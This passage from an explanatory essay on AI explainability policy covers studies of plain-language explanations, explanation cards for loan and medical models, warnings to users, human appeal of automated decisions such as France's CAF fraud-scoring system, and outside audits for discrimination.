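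Each student received one of six policies at random. Three were short and required plain-language documentation and clear explanations of outcomes. The other three added a detailed list of requirements, including language at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13) for untrained users. Within each set, one policy's stated purpose was to preserve people's dignity, another's was to help humans and AI work together, and the third stated no purpose.

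Students who received the longer policies were more likely to mention the device's limitations, its potential for misuse and how to report harm, although many still left these out. But the researchers judged only 2% of all the students' work clear and accessible to end users, and the length of the policy made no detectable difference to this. The purpose stated in the policy had so little effect that the researchers couldn't guess it from a student's explanations.

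Most students said they were writing for medical professionals (81%), and many for patients (48%). Yet 79% reported Cohen's kappa, a statistical measure of agreement, and 59% included a confusion matrix, a table of correct and incorrect classifications. Nearly all highlighted parts of the eye image, often without saying how to interpret the highlights. The researchers had hoped for much simpler explanations that said what the grade means, that it might be wrong, and how to decide what to do next.

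The 2% figure is the researchers' own judgment, since they didn't test the explanations on patients or nurses. The students had no instruction in clinical communication, and their grades didn't depend on following the policy. A medical company would presumably do better, but companies tend to use explanations mainly for their own engineers. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman cites a 2020 study of 20 organizations in which most uses of explanation methods were internal and supported engineering.

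The experiment suggests that a detailed rule can more easily get developers to add an item, such as a way to report harm, than to write clearly. A regulator could instead require developers to test an explanation on the people who will receive it, which few of the students thought of doing.

### Explanation cards

Such a test could check whether the recipient can use the explanation for what she needs. If she wants a different outcome, she needs advice that will still hold when she applies again. Günther and colleagues, who propose explanation cards, describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would be enough, so she plans to earn more and save $5,000 a year for two years. By then her age and income will have changed, and if the bank uses a complex model, either change could lead to another refusal.

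A card would warn her of this in advance. The sample card, based on a German credit dataset, advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account with at least 100 Deutschmarks. It says that her housing and any other loans make no difference, but that a new job or another dependant might. It also says that the advice holds only if she doesn't open a checking account, a condition she would be unlikely to guess. If she opened both accounts on the same visit, the bank might refuse her again.

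To write such a card, the lender has to work out the range within which the card's advice holds and state it in plain words. The card leaves out why savings count and whether they should. It also describes only the present model, so if the lender retrains it before she reapplies, the advice may no longer hold unless the lender has promised to honour it.

Günther and colleagues haven't tested the cards on users, but Xuan and colleagues tested a similar idea. In their experiment, two further groups could question a chatbot while they studied the explanation. One chatbot pointed out when the explanation didn't contain the answer to a question, and why. The other also supplied a second explanation that did. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without a chatbot. The table shows how often people recognized that the explanation they saw didn't contain the answer.

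| What people received beforehand | Feature attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation and a brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that stated its limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that stated its limits and supplied a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, so some of the improvement may come from practice. With feature attributions, they also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell".

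For explanation cards, the results are only moderately encouraging. People who heard about the limits still missed them at least half the time, even though the chatbot had responded to their own questions. A card has to state the limits all at once, which Xuan and colleagues think could overload people. People may also dislike being told about limits. Those who had heard only about the limits of a feature attribution rated it as less detailed than those who had heard nothing about them. The groups didn't differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand, so a company that relied on customer feedback would have little reason to mention any limits.

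### Warnings for the person using the system

A nurse or loan officer mainly needs to know when to distrust the system. A duty based on this need would require warnings about unusual cases, like the message about odd apartments, links to sources where they exist, and perhaps a pause before the user accepts a result. Afroogh and colleagues recommend making users answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?", because people otherwise tend to take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

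Günther and colleagues also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP. A chart of attributions for many patients may show that age adds more to the predicted risk of heart disease in older patients. In one of their examples, the model would still give a particular patient a lower risk if he were older, because changing his age also changes how much his symptoms count. A doctor could naturally conclude the opposite from the chart. The card shows how far the model's response can differ from what the chart suggests, so the doctor can tell when to ignore the chart.

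Such warnings don't explain why the model fails where it does, and they cover only the failures that someone has foreseen. The researchers knew which two apartments were odd because they had chosen them. A hospital may discover that its system is unreliable for a certain type of patient only after the system has been wrong about several of them.

### Appeal to a human

Someone who believes a decision is wrong may care less about the model than about reaching a person who can change the decision. A right of appeal requires a reviewer with the authority and time to reconsider the case, and an applicant who knows which data and reasons to dispute. An appeal can meet both requirements without anyone explaining the model. For example, a reviewer might find that a lender recorded the wrong income and overturn a loan refusal without learning how the model used that figure.

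For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about software that the French benefits agency CAF uses to predict welfare fraud. The software covers 13 million households and flags 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. If one in ten of those flagged appealed, officials would have 10,000 cases a year to reconsider. According to the paper, courts can't accommodate a universal right to contest decisions, so most disputes would have to go through other channels. The experts also distinguished between individual complaints and collective action, which could challenge the system as a whole.

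The CAF software uses logistic regression, a fairly simple formula with a fixed weight for each fact, so the agency could tell a household which facts had raised its score. But explaining individual scores wouldn't answer the civil society groups that complained in 2024 that the system was ineffective and discriminated against marginalized people. The experts stressed that neither explanation nor appeal is effective if the policy behind a system is flawed. The agency could explain every score correctly and hear every appeal fairly, and still investigate the wrong households.

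Reviewers may also defer to the system. If they react like the participants in the study by Matschak and colleagues, a convincing explanation of the refusal could lead them to hold the AI responsible and examine the application less closely. A lender could reduce this risk by having reviewers assess the application before they see the score, as participants did in the apartment experiment where the formula did no detectable harm.

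### Testing and audit by outsiders

An applicant usually can't detect discrimination from her rejection letter. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men who would all repay apply for a loan, and the lender refuses 150 of the women and 100 of the men. Each of the 250 letters could give accurate reasons, and only someone who saw all the decisions would notice the difference. In the Brookings commentary, Newman argues that explanations need independent audits and updated liability rules alongside them, because users shouldn't have to judge whether a system is good enough or to force a company to change it.

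In one of Newman's examples, a simple algorithm assigned exam grades to students in England partly on the basis of their school's past results. This favoured rich schools, and students who learned of it protested in cities around the country. Newman argues from this case that understanding a biased system won't make people trust it. But the explanation was still useful to the students, because they knew exactly what to object to. Her other example, the American case *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, is less encouraging. The court held that neither the lack of an explanation for a criminal risk score nor the possibility of racial bias violated due process.

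An auditor needs to be able to run the model on many cases and compare decisions and outcomes across groups. An applicant won't learn from the results why the lender refused her, and a difference between groups may have several causes. Newman gives no evidence on how well audits have worked.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows whether the people a lender refused would have repaid. An auditor therefore can't count how many good customers of each sex the model turned away, and has to estimate the number, for example from whether refused applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere. A regulator could improve the evidence by having lenders accept a small random sample of the people they would normally refuse. That would cost the lenders money and leave some of those borrowers with debts they can't repay.
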